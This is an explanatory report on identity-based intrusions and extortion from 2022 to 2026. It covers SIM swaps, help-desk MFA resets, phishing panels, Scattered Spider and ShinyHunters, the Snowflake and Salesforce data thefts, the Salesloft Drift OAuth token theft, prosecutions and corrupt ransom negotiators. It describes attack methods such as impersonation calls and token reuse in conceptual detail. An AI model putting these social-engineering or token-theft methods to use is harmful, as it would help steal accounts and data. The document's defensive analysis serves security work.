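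Phone companies routinely move numbers to new SIM cards when customers lose or replace their phones. To steal a number this way, an attacker needs some personal details about the victim and either a phone-company employee they can fool or access to the company's systems. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Lapsus$ obtained some of these details by posing as police. The group took over the accounts of phone-company employees and contractors and made the swaps itself, using the company's customer-management tools.

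Attackers also paid insiders. The Board does not record anyone accepting the $20,000 a week that Lapsus$ offered, but a security researcher told the Board that some shop employees made SIM swaps for as little as $500 to $1,000. These jobs pay badly, and employers do little vetting. Some thieves stole the tablets that shops use to manage customers' accounts.

Lapsus$ also tried to take over the phone accounts of FBI and US Department of Defense staff, but failed because those accounts had extra protection. So at least one phone company already knew how to prevent these swaps but didn't protect every customer the same way. The Board recommended strict identity checks for everyone by default, an option to lock an account against swaps, and a wait of up to 24 hours when a customer can't prove who they are. It also wanted the employee making the swap to log in with a hardware key or a biometric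 check, which would make a stolen staff password much less useful.

A company can avoid the problem by not using texted codes for employee logins. That would also have protected the people whose codes the attackers looked up in Twilio's console, which they could do without swapping a SIM card. Bribery is harder to prevent, because a bribed employee can use a hardware key for the attacker.

### How the help desk can undo a strong login

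| Second proof of identity | SIM swap | Repeated prompts | Fake page that relays the login | Help-desk reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texted code | Vulnerable | Safe | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Code from an app | Safe | Safe | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| App prompt | Safe | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| App prompt with number matching | Safe | Mostly safe | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
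| FIDO2 key | Safe | Safe | Safe | Vulnerable |

Employees lose their phones and hardware keys, so every company needs a way to let them back in, usually through a call to the help desk. An attacker who persuades the help desk to register a new device gets a working login without needing the old key. Criminals reportedly used a call like this against the casino company MGM Resorts in 2023.

Help-desk staff are supposed to solve problems quickly, and they may never have met the person they are talking to. Security questions are a poor check because attackers can find the answers in advance. Phoning the employee back on the number in the company's records is better, but a SIM swap can defeat it. According to Okta, the 0ktapus group prepared for its attacks by phoning employees, posing as support, and trying to learn how their company's logins worked.

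One company that the Board interviewed now checks an employee's identity by video before resetting MFA. This was a clear improvement in 2022, but it is less reassuring now that software can imitate a particular person's face and voice during a live call. For administrators and anyone with access to model weights, requiring an office visit or confirmation from a manager who knows the person would be safer.

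The Board also recommended requiring a fresh login with a phishing-resistant method before every sensitive action. At a help desk, this would stop an attacker who had stolen a support worker's password, but not one who had deceived a real support worker over the phone. A delay like the one the Board proposed for SIM swaps would help with the second kind of attack. If the company alerts the employee through their existing devices and waits a day before resetting a login, an employee who hasn't lost anything can object. But an employee who really has lost a key would lose a day's work, so companies are likely to make exceptions, and attackers will ask for them. Giving everyone a spare key would reduce the number of reset calls that the help desk has to judge.

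### Fake logins and passkeys in 2025 and 2026

Criminals no longer need to build their own fake login pages. In September 2025, Cloudflare and Microsoft disrupted RaccoonO365, a service that rented out tools for stealing Microsoft 365 logins (Cloudflare, 2025). The tools could get past MFA, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Cloudflare Participates in Global Operation to Disrupt RaccoonO365*. Phishing was still the most common way attackers got in among the incidents Cisco's investigators handled, according to Cisco's *How to Defend Your Hybrid Workforce in 2026*, although that is an advertisement for a webinar about Cisco's products.

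The 0ktapus method is also still in use. *Special Alert*, by the security company Silent Push, describes a campaign against Okta and other single sign-on accounts at more than 100 large companies, run by an alliance of criminals from Scattered Spider, Lapsus$ and ShinyHunters. Silent Push identified the campaign from a surge in new phishing sites, so the figure is for companies targeted, not companies breached. In June 2026 it reported that the group was still active. The attackers use live phishing panels, which let them control the fake page while the victim is using it. The panels work well with a phone call, because the caller can talk the victim through whatever step the real site requires next.

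Passkeys should make this much harder. A passkey is a FIDO2 login that can be stored on an ordinary phone or laptop, so a company doesn't have to buy everyone a separate hardware key. The Cyber Safety Review Board noted in 2023 that the major browsers, operating systems and smartphones already supported FIDO logins, but that many organisations found the stronger methods awkward to adopt. The 2026 campaign suggests that many large companies still accept logins that fake pages can relay, since otherwise the attackers would have had little reason to build so many of them.

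Passkeys protect an account only if the older login methods are turned off. If an account accepts either a passkey or a texted code, an attacker will ask for the code. Some passkeys also sync through a personal Google or Apple account so that they work on all of a person's devices. This is a risk because attackers got the Cisco employee's password through a synced personal account. Companies can avoid that risk by accepting only passkeys that stay on one device.

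Attackers can also wait until an employee has logged in, then use an infostealer to copy the login cookie, which may let them into the account without a password or passkey. The Board suggested replacing cookies automatically, perhaps every hour, and tying each one to a single device so that a copy won't work elsewhere. Okta currently advises tying administrators' sessions to the network address where they began. None of these measures would have protected the Salesforce users whom criminals phoned in 2025, because those users were properly logged in when the callers persuaded them to connect a malicious application.

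## Scattered Spider and the Com, 2022–2026

US prosecutors attribute the 0ktapus texts of 2022 to Scattered Spider, a group of young hackers from an online scene called the Com, short for "the Community". The Com is a loose set of English-speaking chat groups, mostly on Telegram and Discord, with no leader or fixed membership. Many participants are teenagers. Lapsus$ and the data thieves ShinyHunters also came from the Com, according to *‘Selfish Bravado’ Behind TfL Cyber-Attack, Judge Says as Pair Jailed* (Poireault, 2026). The FBI warned in July 2025 that parts of the Com also sexually exploit children and carry out violence for hire.

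The security company CrowdStrike coined the name Scattered Spider for a group that Microsoft calls Octo Tempest and Mandiant calls UNC3944. Each company defined the group from the break-ins it had seen, so the names may not cover exactly the same people. The US Department of Justice's *United Kingdom National Charged in Connection with Multiple Cyber Attacks*, from September 2025, treats all three, along with 0ktapus, as names for one group. Some hackers now call themselves Scattered Spider, so an attack claimed under that name may be the work of people the investigators never meant by it.

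### What holds the Com together

SIM swapping was an early source of money. According to US prosecutors cited in *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (Krebs, 2026), Thalha Jubair, an East Londoner whom a British court jailed in 2026, helped run the Telegram channel Star Chat. Its members tricked phone-company employees into giving up their logins, then charged customers to redirect a chosen phone number. Customers could then take over the number owner's accounts without knowing how to break into a phone company. Krebs also reports that Jubair, at 15, sold fake emergency requests for users' data, which were sent to technology companies from hacked police and government email accounts. Recursion Team, a forerunner of Lapsus$, had posed as police in the same way.

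The work is easy to divide, which helps with recruitment. One person can build the fake login page while another finds phone numbers and a third makes the calls. A caller needs fluent English and a convincing manner more than technical skill, and the Com has many English-speaking teenagers.

Members also compete for status. In 2024 Jubair and Owen Flowers broke into Transport for London (TfL) and streamed part of the attack to a live audience. The judge blamed the attack partly on "selfish bravado". Flowers seems to have cared more about fame than money, according to Computer Weekly's *Scattered Spider hackers sentenced over TfL attack*. Neither spent conspicuously, although millions of pounds in cryptocurrency passed through accounts they controlled.

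Peter Stokes, whom US prosecutors accuse of belonging to Scattered Spider, showed off by posting pictures of cash, watches and a chain spelling "Hack the Planet", according to CyberScoop's *Alleged longstanding member of Scattered Spider extradited to US*.

Displays of wealth are risky because members of the Com rob each other, and a member who stole his cryptocurrency can't easily ask the police to recover it. According to press reports, a rival gang sent men in 2023 to the home of Tyler Buchanan, one of the 0ktapus attackers. The men assaulted Buchanan's mother and threatened to burn him with a blowtorch unless he gave up the keys to his cryptocurrency.

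Microsoft reported in October 2023 that the group had also threatened specific employees of target companies to get their work passwords, phoning and texting them and mentioning their home addresses and relatives. A hardware key gives little protection against threats or bribery.

### MGM Resorts and Caesars

In mid-2023 Scattered Spider became an affiliate of the ransomware group BlackCat, also called ALPHV. Microsoft considered this notable because Eastern European ransomware groups had historically refused to work with English-speaking criminals. BlackCat gained callers who could deceive American help desk staff.

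That summer attackers got into the casino company Caesars Entertainment by deceiving an outside IT support firm, Caesars disclosed in a September regulatory filing. They copied its loyalty-programme database, which included many customers' driving-licence and Social Security numbers. The Wall Street Journal reported that Caesars paid about $15 million, roughly half of what the attackers had demanded. Caesars did not mention a payment in the filing. It wrote that it had taken steps to ensure that the thieves deleted the data, which very likely meant paying them, but that it could not guarantee the deletion.

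On 11 September 2023, MGM Resorts disclosed that it had been attacked. The attackers reportedly found an employee on LinkedIn, then posed as that person in a ten-minute call to the help desk. This account comes from the criminals, not MGM, but it is believable because Okta had warned less than two weeks earlier that callers were persuading American companies' help desks to reset administrators' MFA. BlackCat claimed to have encrypted more than 100 of MGM's servers after the company began shutting systems down.

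MGM did not pay the ransom. Slot machines, room keys and booking systems failed, and the attack cost the company an estimated $100 million, according to *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme* (Martin, 2026). MGM told investors it had lost the same amount in earnings.

On these numbers, Caesars, which paid, seems to have lost less than MGM, but the two attacks did different kinds of damage. Caesars said the attack had not disrupted its casinos, so it paid mainly to keep data private, whereas MGM lost money because its systems were down. Paying might have shortened MGM's recovery, but it would not have prevented the first days of disruption.

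### The British retailers

In April 2025 attackers hit Marks & Spencer (M&S), the Co-op and Harrods within about two weeks. M&S's chairman told a parliamentary committee that the attackers had got in by impersonating someone, and that a third party was involved. The attackers used ransomware from DragonForce. M&S stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks and initially expected the attack to cut its profit by about £300 million. The chairman would not say whether M&S had paid a ransom.

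The Co-op shut down parts of its network, apparently before the attackers could encrypt it. The attackers still copied the personal details of 6.5 million members, and the company estimated that it lost £206 million in sales. It was still trying to recover in September 2026 (Armstrong, 2026, *Co-op sees funeral boost in hunt for turnaround from cyber-attack*). Harrods restricted internet access at its sites and kept its shops open.

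British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 that July (Krebs, 2025, *UK Arrests Four in ‘Scattered Spider’ Ransom Group*). Flowers and Jubair were among them. A year later, prosecutors had still not charged anyone over the three attacks, according to The Record's *Scattered Spider hackers sentenced to 5.5 years*. The claim that Scattered Spider attacked the retailers therefore comes from investigators and journalists, and no court has tested it.

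The attackers also turned to American companies. In May 2025 Stokes and others allegedly hacked a luxury jewellery retailer and demanded about $8 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Alleged Member of Criminal Cyber Hacking Group “Scattered Spider” Arrested in Finland*. The retailer's security staff forced the hackers out and the company paid them nothing, but the attack cost it at least $2 million.

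### Outsourced support as a way in

Attackers reached Okta through a support contractor in 2022 and used outside firms again at Caesars and apparently at M&S. Buchanan's group targeted outsourcing companies and IT suppliers as well as technology firms, according to his plea agreement, summarised in the US Department of Justice's *British National Sentenced to 6 Years in Federal Prison* (2026). Some of its phishing texts appeared to come from the victim's IT supplier. Employees who are used to hearing from an outside support firm have less reason to suspect such a message.

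A contractor's staff are even less likely than a company's own staff to know the employee on the phone. They may also answer calls for several clients, so a caller who learns how the contractor checks identity for one client can try the same approach on the other clients.

A lawsuit filed in 2025 suggests how weak help-desk identity checks can be. The cleaning-products company Clorox alleged that help-desk staff at its contractor, Cognizant, gave a caller new passwords and reset MFA in August 2023 without checking the caller's identity. News reports have linked the attack on Clorox to Scattered Spider. Clorox asked for $380 million in damages. Cognizant replied that it had provided only limited help-desk services and was not responsible for Clorox's security.

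A caller can deceive a contractor's staff without breaking into the contractor's systems. Tata Consultancy Services, which provided IT support to M&S, said that none of its systems or users had been compromised. That could be true even if a caller had deceived one of its staff.

At TfL, Flowers and Jubair started with partial login details bought or collected from criminal forums. They then asked for an MFA reset and succeeded only after several attempts, according to a British police official quoted by Poireault. Each refusal was a chance to raise the alarm, which a help desk misses if it treats every call separately. Flagging a refused reset can make the next attempt much harder.

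Recovery took far longer than the calls. All 27,000 TfL employees had to come to an office to reset their passwords, presumably because TfL could no longer be sure who was making remote requests. The attack cost TfL £29 million in losses and recovery, plus £10 million in lost income. The trains and buses kept running, but the National Crime Agency (NCA), which investigated, also says that a shutdown of the transport network could have cost the economy up to £56 billion, about as much as London produces in a month.

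Technology companies also use outside support, and some, such as Okta and Twilio, are suppliers themselves. An AI company can let a contractor reset ordinary accounts while its own staff handle the most sensitive resets.

### The prosecutions

| Defendant | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Noah Urban, Florida | Phishing and cryptocurrency theft | Guilty plea; 10 years and $13 million in restitution, August 2025 |
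| Tyler Buchanan, Dundee | Phishing and cryptocurrency theft | Guilty plea, April 2026; 6 years, November 2026 |
| Ahmed Elbadawy, Texas | Phishing and cryptocurrency theft | Guilty plea; 45 months, 2026 |
| Evans Osiebo, Texas | Phishing and cryptocurrency theft | 45 months, 2026 |
| Joel Evans, North Carolina | Phishing and cryptocurrency theft | 2 years, 2026 |
| Owen Flowers, Walsall | TfL and two US healthcare companies | Guilty plea, June 2026; 5½ years, July 2026 |
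| Thalha Jubair, London | TfL | Guilty plea, June 2026; 5½ years, July 2026; separate US charges |
| Peter Stokes, US and Estonian citizen | Alleged break-ins and extortion | In US custody after extradition in June 2026 |

The first five men, whom US prosecutors charged together, used what they had stolen from companies to find people who owned cryptocurrency, then emptied their accounts. Buchanan admitted to a conspiracy that took more than $11.6 million from individuals. Prosecutors sought about $17.6 million in cryptocurrency, cars, jewellery and designer bags from Elbadawy alone (Kapko, 2026, *Early Scattered Spider member pleads guilty to cybercrime spree*). That is more than the sum in Buchanan's case, possibly because cryptocurrency prices rose or because Elbadawy had other income.

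The conspiracy that Buchanan admitted ended in April 2023, five months before the attack on MGM, so the dates do not fit Martin's link between that attack and the charges against the five. None of the sentences in the table was for the casino attacks, although Las Vegas police took a teenage suspect into custody over them in September 2025.

US prosecutors allege that Jubair and his associates carried out about 120 break-ins between May 2022 and September 2025, and that victims paid them more than $115 million. The average is a little under $1 million per break-in, including those that earned nothing. The alleged victims include the US federal courts, and Jubair allegedly phoned help desks to get passwords reset, according to Fortune (2025). He has not stood trial on these charges, which carry a maximum of 95 years in prison.

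In July 2024 investigators seized a server that Jubair allegedly controlled, along with cryptocurrency then worth about $36 million. Prosecutors say he moved another $8.4 million out of reach during the seizure. A takeaway order helped police identify him, because he paid for it with gift vouchers bought with funds from a cryptocurrency wallet they had already linked to Scattered Spider.

Victims who go to the police early make convictions more likely. The head of the NCA's cybercrime unit said the TfL convictions would probably have been impossible if TfL had not gone to the police early. A company that pays a ransom without telling the police may get its systems back sooner, but investigators lose evidence they could have used against the attackers.

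### Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters

In August 2025 a Telegram channel named Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters appeared. Its operators said they came from Scattered Spider, Lapsus$ and ShinyHunters. They claimed responsibility for that year's thefts of Salesforce customers' data, taunted their victims and threatened to publish the data. They also claimed responsibility for the attack that stopped car production at Jaguar Land Rover in September, and posted screenshots they said came from the company's systems.

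The name was useful whether or not the three groups had merged, because executives who had read about the attacks on MGM or M&S would take a threat from Scattered Spider more seriously than one from an unknown crew. Anyone who could get into the channel could use the name to make threats more credible.

In September the group announced its retirement, days before police arrested Jubair and Flowers again, as Tom's Hardware noted. In early October it opened a leak site naming 39 companies whose Salesforce data it claimed to hold. American and French police soon seized BreachForums, a criminal forum the group had used, but the extortion continued.

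### One network or a set of brand names

Jubair's case is the best evidence for a single continuing network. In 2023 a court gave him an 18-month youth rehabilitation order for offences connected with Lapsus$. Reporting restrictions protected his identity at the time, but he appears to be the unnamed 17-year-old convicted alongside Arion Kurtaj, since the age, the year and the order all match. US prosecutors also allege that he took part in the 0ktapus campaign and kept extorting companies until September 2025. If they are right, he connects Lapsus$, Star Chat, 0ktapus and the later ransoms. Stokes was also allegedly active from 2022 to 2025.

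The attackers who phoned help desks in 2023 were still using that method in 2025, and the security company ReliaQuest found signs that Scattered Spider and ShinyHunters were working together. But shared methods are weak evidence of shared membership, because thousands of people in the Com could copy a phone script, and news reports described the calls in enough detail for outsiders to copy them too.

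Other facts suggest that the names covered changing sets of people. The five men charged together in the United States stole mainly from individuals, while the later attackers extorted companies. The ransomware supplier changed from BlackCat to DragonForce. Members also robbed one another, which would be unusual in a disciplined organisation, and anyone could use the names on Telegram.

The evidence suggests that a small number of people stayed active for years, working with different partners and taking up new names. A company trying to judge the threat would therefore learn more from who is active and how they get in than from the name on a ransom note. Any total attributed to "Scattered Spider", including the $115 million, also depends on which attackers prosecutors count as members.

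### Whether arrests stop the attacks

Arrests made some difference to Scattered Spider's attacks but did not stop them, which suggests that it is more than a name but not a single organisation.

The arrests of 2024 did not stop the group. Police arrested Urban in January and Buchanan in June, and investigators seized the server in July. The attack on TfL began on 31 August. When police arrested Flowers a week later, they found him hacking two American healthcare companies. He got bail, then breached its conditions, which included limits on his use of devices. According to the US complaint, Jubair took part in attacks on an American infrastructure company in October 2024 and on the US courts in January 2025. The attacks on British retailers followed in April.

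The four arrests of July 2025 had a more visible effect. Later that month, Mandiant said it had seen no new break-ins it could attribute directly to Scattered Spider since the arrests, but warned that other criminals were using similar methods. Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters appeared within weeks.

British police arrested Jubair and Flowers again on 16 September 2025, and this time a court kept them in custody. The National Crime Agency says its action against them "effectively halted" the group, and that Microsoft agrees the arrests seriously weakened it. The NCA is judging its own work, but Microsoft has less reason to exaggerate. According to SecurityWeek, hackers calling themselves Scattered Spider kept claiming attacks into the first months of 2026, but in July it reported no new claims in recent months. The Record dates the arrests that disrupted the group to September 2024, but arrests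 made then cannot have halted it, because the retail attacks came seven months later.

Attackers who go quiet under one name may also have switched to another. Silent Push still saw the alliance's phishing campaign active in June 2026, and in November a new leak site appeared under the ShinyHunters name, despite arrests in that group too. Arrests therefore seem to have removed some capable attackers and damaged the Scattered Spider name, but other people kept using its methods.

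Slow investigations limit what arrests can achieve. Buchanan was sentenced three and a half years after the end of the conspiracy he admitted. Microsoft identified Stokes to the authorities in October 2024, while he was still a minor, and Finnish police arrested him in April 2026 as he was about to fly to Japan. In the 18 months between, he allegedly took part in the attacks on the jewellery retailer and an American insurance company. Police usually wait until known hackers are adults before arresting them, according to CyberScoop, although British police arrested Flowers at 17.

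## Data theft through Snowflake, Salesforce and connected applications, 2024–2026

From 2024, extortion crews increasingly stole data from shared online services instead of breaking into each victim's network. Many companies keep their sales records and support requests in Salesforce, or load copies of large databases into Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for thousands of firms. A thief who gets into one customer's account can often use the same method on the next, because the service works much the same way for every customer. The thief doesn't need ransomware and never passes through the network that the victim's security staff monitor.

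### Snowflake's customers, 2024

In spring 2024, attackers logged in to Snowflake customers' accounts with passwords that infostealer malware had copied from computers Snowflake did not own, according to SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks*, which summarises Mandiant's investigation. The accounts did not use MFA, so a stolen password was enough to log in. Mandiant traced some of the infections back to 2020, which means some companies had not changed their passwords for years.

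The commonly cited figure of 165 victims is uncertain. SecurityWeek describes about 165 organisations as affected, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* gives the same number for customers warned that they might be exposed. The attackers advertised the stolen data on criminal forums and demanded between $300,000 and $5 million each from up to ten victims, SC Magazine reported. They also threatened to kill security researchers investigating them.

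Hackers stole records showing whom nearly all of AT&T's roughly 110 million mobile customers had called and texted over several months of 2022, though not what they said. AT&T reportedly paid about $370,000 to have the data deleted, or about a third of a cent per customer, far less than the top demand. The payment may not have protected the data. In November 2024 another hacker posted what he said were AT&T call logs of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, and threatened to release more unless the company contacted him.

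The hacker was Cameron Wagenius, a US soldier who pleaded guilty in 2025 to extortion and other charges. Canadian police arrested Connor Moucka in Ontario in October 2024 at the request of the United States. A US indictment accuses Moucka and John Binns, an American living in Turkey, of extorting 36 bitcoin, then worth about $2.5 million, from at least three victims. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, estimates that the attackers made more than $2 million. That is a low return for a campaign that may have reached 165 organisations, and most of the victims seem to have paid nothing.

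Nobody had broken into Snowflake's own systems, as the company pointed out, but it had let customers protect very large databases with only a password. In October 2024 it began requiring MFA by default for people using new accounts.

### Phone calls to Salesforce customers, 2025

In the first half of 2025, attackers posing as IT support phoned employees of companies that used Salesforce. They talked each employee through connecting an application that looked like Data Loader, a Salesforce tool for moving records in bulk, but was a modified version the attackers controlled. Once the employee approved it, Salesforce issued it an OAuth token, which let the attackers export any records the employee could see.

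The employee was properly logged in, so limiting who could approve applications would have helped more than a stronger login. In September 2025 Salesforce began blocking most users from connecting applications that their company's administrators had not installed.

Google's investigators described the campaign in June 2025, and in August the company confirmed that it was also a victim. The attackers had taken contact details and notes about small and medium-sized businesses from one of its Salesforce accounts. Other victims included Cisco, the insurer Allianz Life and the airline Qantas, which lost data on about 5.7 million customers.

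Extortion emails signed "ShinyHunters" followed, in some cases months after the theft. In October the Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters alliance listed 39 Salesforce customers on its leak site and demanded money from Salesforce itself. A payment from Salesforce would have saved the alliance from negotiating with dozens of victims one by one. Salesforce refused to pay, and the alliance then published data from several of the listed companies, including Qantas.

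### The Salesloft Drift tokens

In August 2025 attackers reached Salesforce customers without phoning anyone, by going through Drift, an AI chat agent for website visitors. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce so that it could look up and save customer records, and Drift's owner, Salesloft, held the OAuth tokens for these connections. Salesloft confirmed that intruders had been in its development platform between March and June and stole the tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm MWE. ShinyHunters told the news site BleepingComputer that it had found tokens by scanning Salesloft's source code for secrets. Lapsus$ had searched its victims' code in a similar way.

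The attackers used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the campaign, describes them exporting customer accounts, sales opportunities, user lists and support cases from one company after another. Such exports are easy to automate because standard Salesforce records have the same structure at every company. The attackers deleted the export jobs afterwards, but the logs survived.

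On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every Drift token for Salesforce. Eight days later Google confirmed that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It then advised Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as stolen.

Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025). ShinyHunters, which claimed responsibility, put the number at 760 companies. Google's similar figure makes this claim more believable than most, but nobody outside the group has confirmed its count of 1.5 billion stolen records. The security companies Cloudflare, Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks, CyberArk and Proofpoint all disclosed thefts. Cloudflare had used hardware keys to stop the 0ktapus attackers three years earlier.

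In November attackers used the same approach against Gainsight, another company whose software connects to Salesforce. Google knew of more than 200 Salesforce accounts that might be affected, and ShinyHunters claimed 285.

### Why MFA does not protect a stolen token

MFA checks a person at login, and a connected application needs someone to log in only once. To connect Drift, an administrator signs in to Salesforce, passes MFA and approves the connection. Salesforce then gives Drift an access token, which Drift sends with each request for data. The access token soon expires, so Salesforce also gives Drift a much longer-lasting refresh token, which Drift can exchange for new access tokens.

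After this, Salesforce checks only that the token is valid and what it permits. It doesn't show a login page or ask for a second proof, because Drift has to work when no employee is there to provide one. A thief who copies the tokens can get the same data from another computer, whether the administrator approved the connection with a texted code or a FIDO2 key. Changing the administrator's password may not help, because the token is a separate credential. The thief keeps access until the token expires or someone cancels it.

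The secret in a FIDO2 key never leaves the device, but an ordinary OAuth token is itself the secret, and the application has to store it. Some services can tie a token to a cryptographic key that the application holds, which makes a copied token useless on its own. This is an improvement, but an intruder with deep enough access to the supplier's systems might copy the cryptographic key as well.

Attackers tried a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Companies can also limit what a token permits. For example, a chat agent may need to look up a customer's name, but it seldom needs to export every support case.

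| Campaign | What the attackers used | Would MFA for employees have stopped it? | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake, 2024 | Passwords copied by infostealers | In most cases | About 165 organisations warned |
| Calls to Salesforce customers, 2025 | An application that an employee approved | No | 39 companies named on a leak site |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | OAuth tokens stolen from a supplier | No | More than 700 organisations potentially affected |
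| Gainsight, November 2025 | OAuth tokens stolen from a supplier | No | More than 200 Salesforce accounts potentially affected |

In 2026 attackers reached Snowflake customers again through Anodot, a data-monitoring service that some of them had connected to their accounts. More than a dozen companies received extortion demands. Rockstar Games, which Arion Kurtaj had hacked in 2022, confirmed a breach and said it had lost only a limited amount of unimportant internal data. Requiring MFA had made it harder to log in to Snowflake as an employee, but it did not block access through applications that customers had already connected. In October a different group sent messages to customers of the clothing retailer ASOS through its app, then claimed to have broken into the company's Snowflake account. ASOS said only that customer details might have been accessed (Waqas, 2026, *ASOS Hackers Hijack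 App Notifications, Claim Snowflake Data Breach*).

### When a support ticket opens other systems

The thieves mostly took customer records from Salesforce, such as names, phone numbers and sales notes. These can be used for fraud and to make a phone call to an employee sound convincing, but they don't give access to any system by themselves. Source code is more sensitive, but companies rarely keep it in Salesforce. Support tickets can be more dangerous than they look, because a customer who wants a problem fixed quickly may paste in a configuration file, a log or a password.

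After exporting the data, the Drift attackers searched it for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud service and access tokens for Snowflake. Larsen and colleagues believe such secrets were their main target. A support ticket in one company's Salesforce account could therefore give them access to another company's database. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in its stolen tickets. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had used them.

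A secret in a ticket opens another system only if it still works and the system accepts it from the thief's computer. Many fail because passwords change and a company may require MFA or an approved network address. Keys meant for software are the most dangerous because they often last for years and, like OAuth tokens, work without MFA.

A theft from one company's support system can spread to its customers, as happened at Okta in 2023. An intruder took files that 134 customers had sent to Okta. Some were recordings of browser sessions, made to help diagnose faults, that contained working login cookies. The intruder used the cookies to take over sessions at five customers, including Cloudflare. Cloudflare then replaced thousands of credentials but missed four that it wrongly believed were unused. That November, an attacker used those four to reach its internal documentation and some of its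 source code. Cloudflare thought the attacker probably worked for a state, which suggests that extortion crews are not the only ones who exploit stolen support files.

Companies can reduce the risk by scanning support tickets for secrets when they arrive and deleting old tickets. Cancelling stolen credentials is harder because they usually belong to the customer, whom the company that lost the ticket can only warn.

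### ShinyHunters before and during 2026

ShinyHunters has used most of these methods under one name since about 2020. People living in France originally ran it, and it began by stealing and selling databases of users' details. An American court sentenced one French member, Sébastien Raoult, to three years in prison in January 2024, and French police arrested four more suspects in June 2025, but the attacks continued. *Gotta Breach 'Em All! The Journey Of ShinyHunters*, an October 2026 history by the security company Sekoia, describes several separate sets of attackers sharing the ShinyHunters name, which would explain why arresting individual members did not stop the attacks.

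Sekoia also finds that the group chose its victims each year by which kind of access was easiest to exploit in bulk. It moved from exposed cloud storage to Snowflake accounts without MFA, then to Salesforce applications. In January 2026, callers using the ShinyHunters name were tricking employees into giving up their single sign-on logins. In March, the group claimed to have taken data from about 400 companies whose Salesforce-based websites had settings that exposed it to outsiders.

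The group exploited a zero-day flaw in Oracle's PeopleSoft, software that universities and companies use to manage student and staff records. Google saw attacks between 27 May and 9 June and warned more than 100 organisations. This was a change, because the Cyber Safety Review Board had heard of no zero-day exploits in the attacks by Lapsus$ and similar groups. Companies can no longer assume that keeping software up to date and staff alert to phone calls will be enough to protect them from such crews.

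The group earned far more in 2026 than the Snowflake attackers had. The FBI says the group extorted over $70 million in roughly the first nine months of the year. InternetUA's *Кібербезпекового топменеджера Едварда Дубровського заарештували у США* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on BleepingComputer, says the FBI also counts more than 140 organisations breached in a year. The two periods may not match exactly, but the figures suggest an average of about half a million dollars per victim, including those who paid nothing. A few large payments could account for much of the total. The group demanded $65 million from the Canadian company Telus, though there is no evidence that Telus paid.

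The attack on Canvas, an online platform for schools and universities, suggests why victims gave in. In May attackers replaced the Canvas login page with a message telling schools to negotiate. Within days Instructure, which runs Canvas, announced an "agreement" with the attackers. The FBI then issued a public warning about the attack and urged victims not to pay.

### The FBI theft and the arrests

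On 22 September 2026 ShinyHunters claimed that it had broken into the FBI and held sensitive data on almost all of its agents and on job applicants. The group said the attack was retaliation for the May warning, according to The Hacker News' *ShinyHunters Claims FBI Breach* (2026). The FBI said it was aware of the claims and was investigating. The group had visibly changed the bureau's recruitment website, so it had some access, but how much data it took is less certain. Later reports describe data on thousands of agents, including medical records and home addresses, which may fall short of the "almost all" that the group claimed.

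The group gave the FBI a week to withdraw its warning. Before the deadline, it said that it had never planned to publish or sell the data and that the ultimatum was part of a marketing campaign, according to Waqas (2026), in *ShinyHunters Says FBI Data Won't Be Leaked When Ultimatum Ends*. This explanation may have been a way to back down, but such a campaign would also make commercial sense. The FBI was advising victims not to pay, and a group that depends on ransoms needs victims to believe that refusing is risky.

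Dutch police had arrested a suspected leader a week before the announcement. They detained the 24-year-old Amsterdam man on 15 September, and a court ordered him held for 90 days (Corder, 2026, *Dutch police arrest a suspected ShinyHunters member; court orders 90-day detention*). Press reports identify him as Pepijn van der Stap, who received a four-year sentence for extortion and money laundering in 2023 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Amsterdam man arrested over links to ShinyHunters hacking group*). A teenager known as Rey then took over the group. By early October, Jordanian authorities had detained Rey, who was reportedly cooperating with the FBI.

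Police seized van der Stap's devices while he was logged in to Signal, so they could read his recent messages. *Feds Suspect Ransom Negotiator Ran ShinyHunters Extortion Site* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the messages included frequent conversations with executives at firms that victims hire to negotiate ransoms. Krebs's source said these executives often knew about new victims before the victims did. One of them allegedly knew that ShinyHunters had stolen FBI data and did not report it. If the allegation is true, the theft had begun by 15 September, before the arrest that put Rey in charge.

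The FBI arrested that executive, Edward Dubrovsky, a 54-year-old Canadian, in Pennsylvania on 8 October. He had recently published a book on responding to cyber extortion. He is charged with conspiracy to extort money by threatening to disclose information and with interfering with commerce by threats, according to court records summarised in *FBI Arrests Executive at Ransomware Negotiation Firm* (Krebs, 2026). The full complaint is sealed. A prosecutor told the court that Dubrovsky had worked on behalf of the attackers and defrauded his clients. His lawyer replied that the allegations were completely untested.

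Krebs's sources said investigators also suspect at least one executive at a large American consulting firm of helping to run a website called Shinywire. From May to October, the site listed nearly 100 victims, with samples of their files and a seven-day deadline to start negotiating. Krebs did not name the executive, who had not been charged.

Angelo Martino, an American negotiator, has been convicted for selling his clients' payment limits to BlackCat. A negotiator who works for both sides knows how much a victim's insurance covers and how frightened its managers are, and can advise them to pay. A victim can limit the damage by not telling the negotiator the most it would pay.

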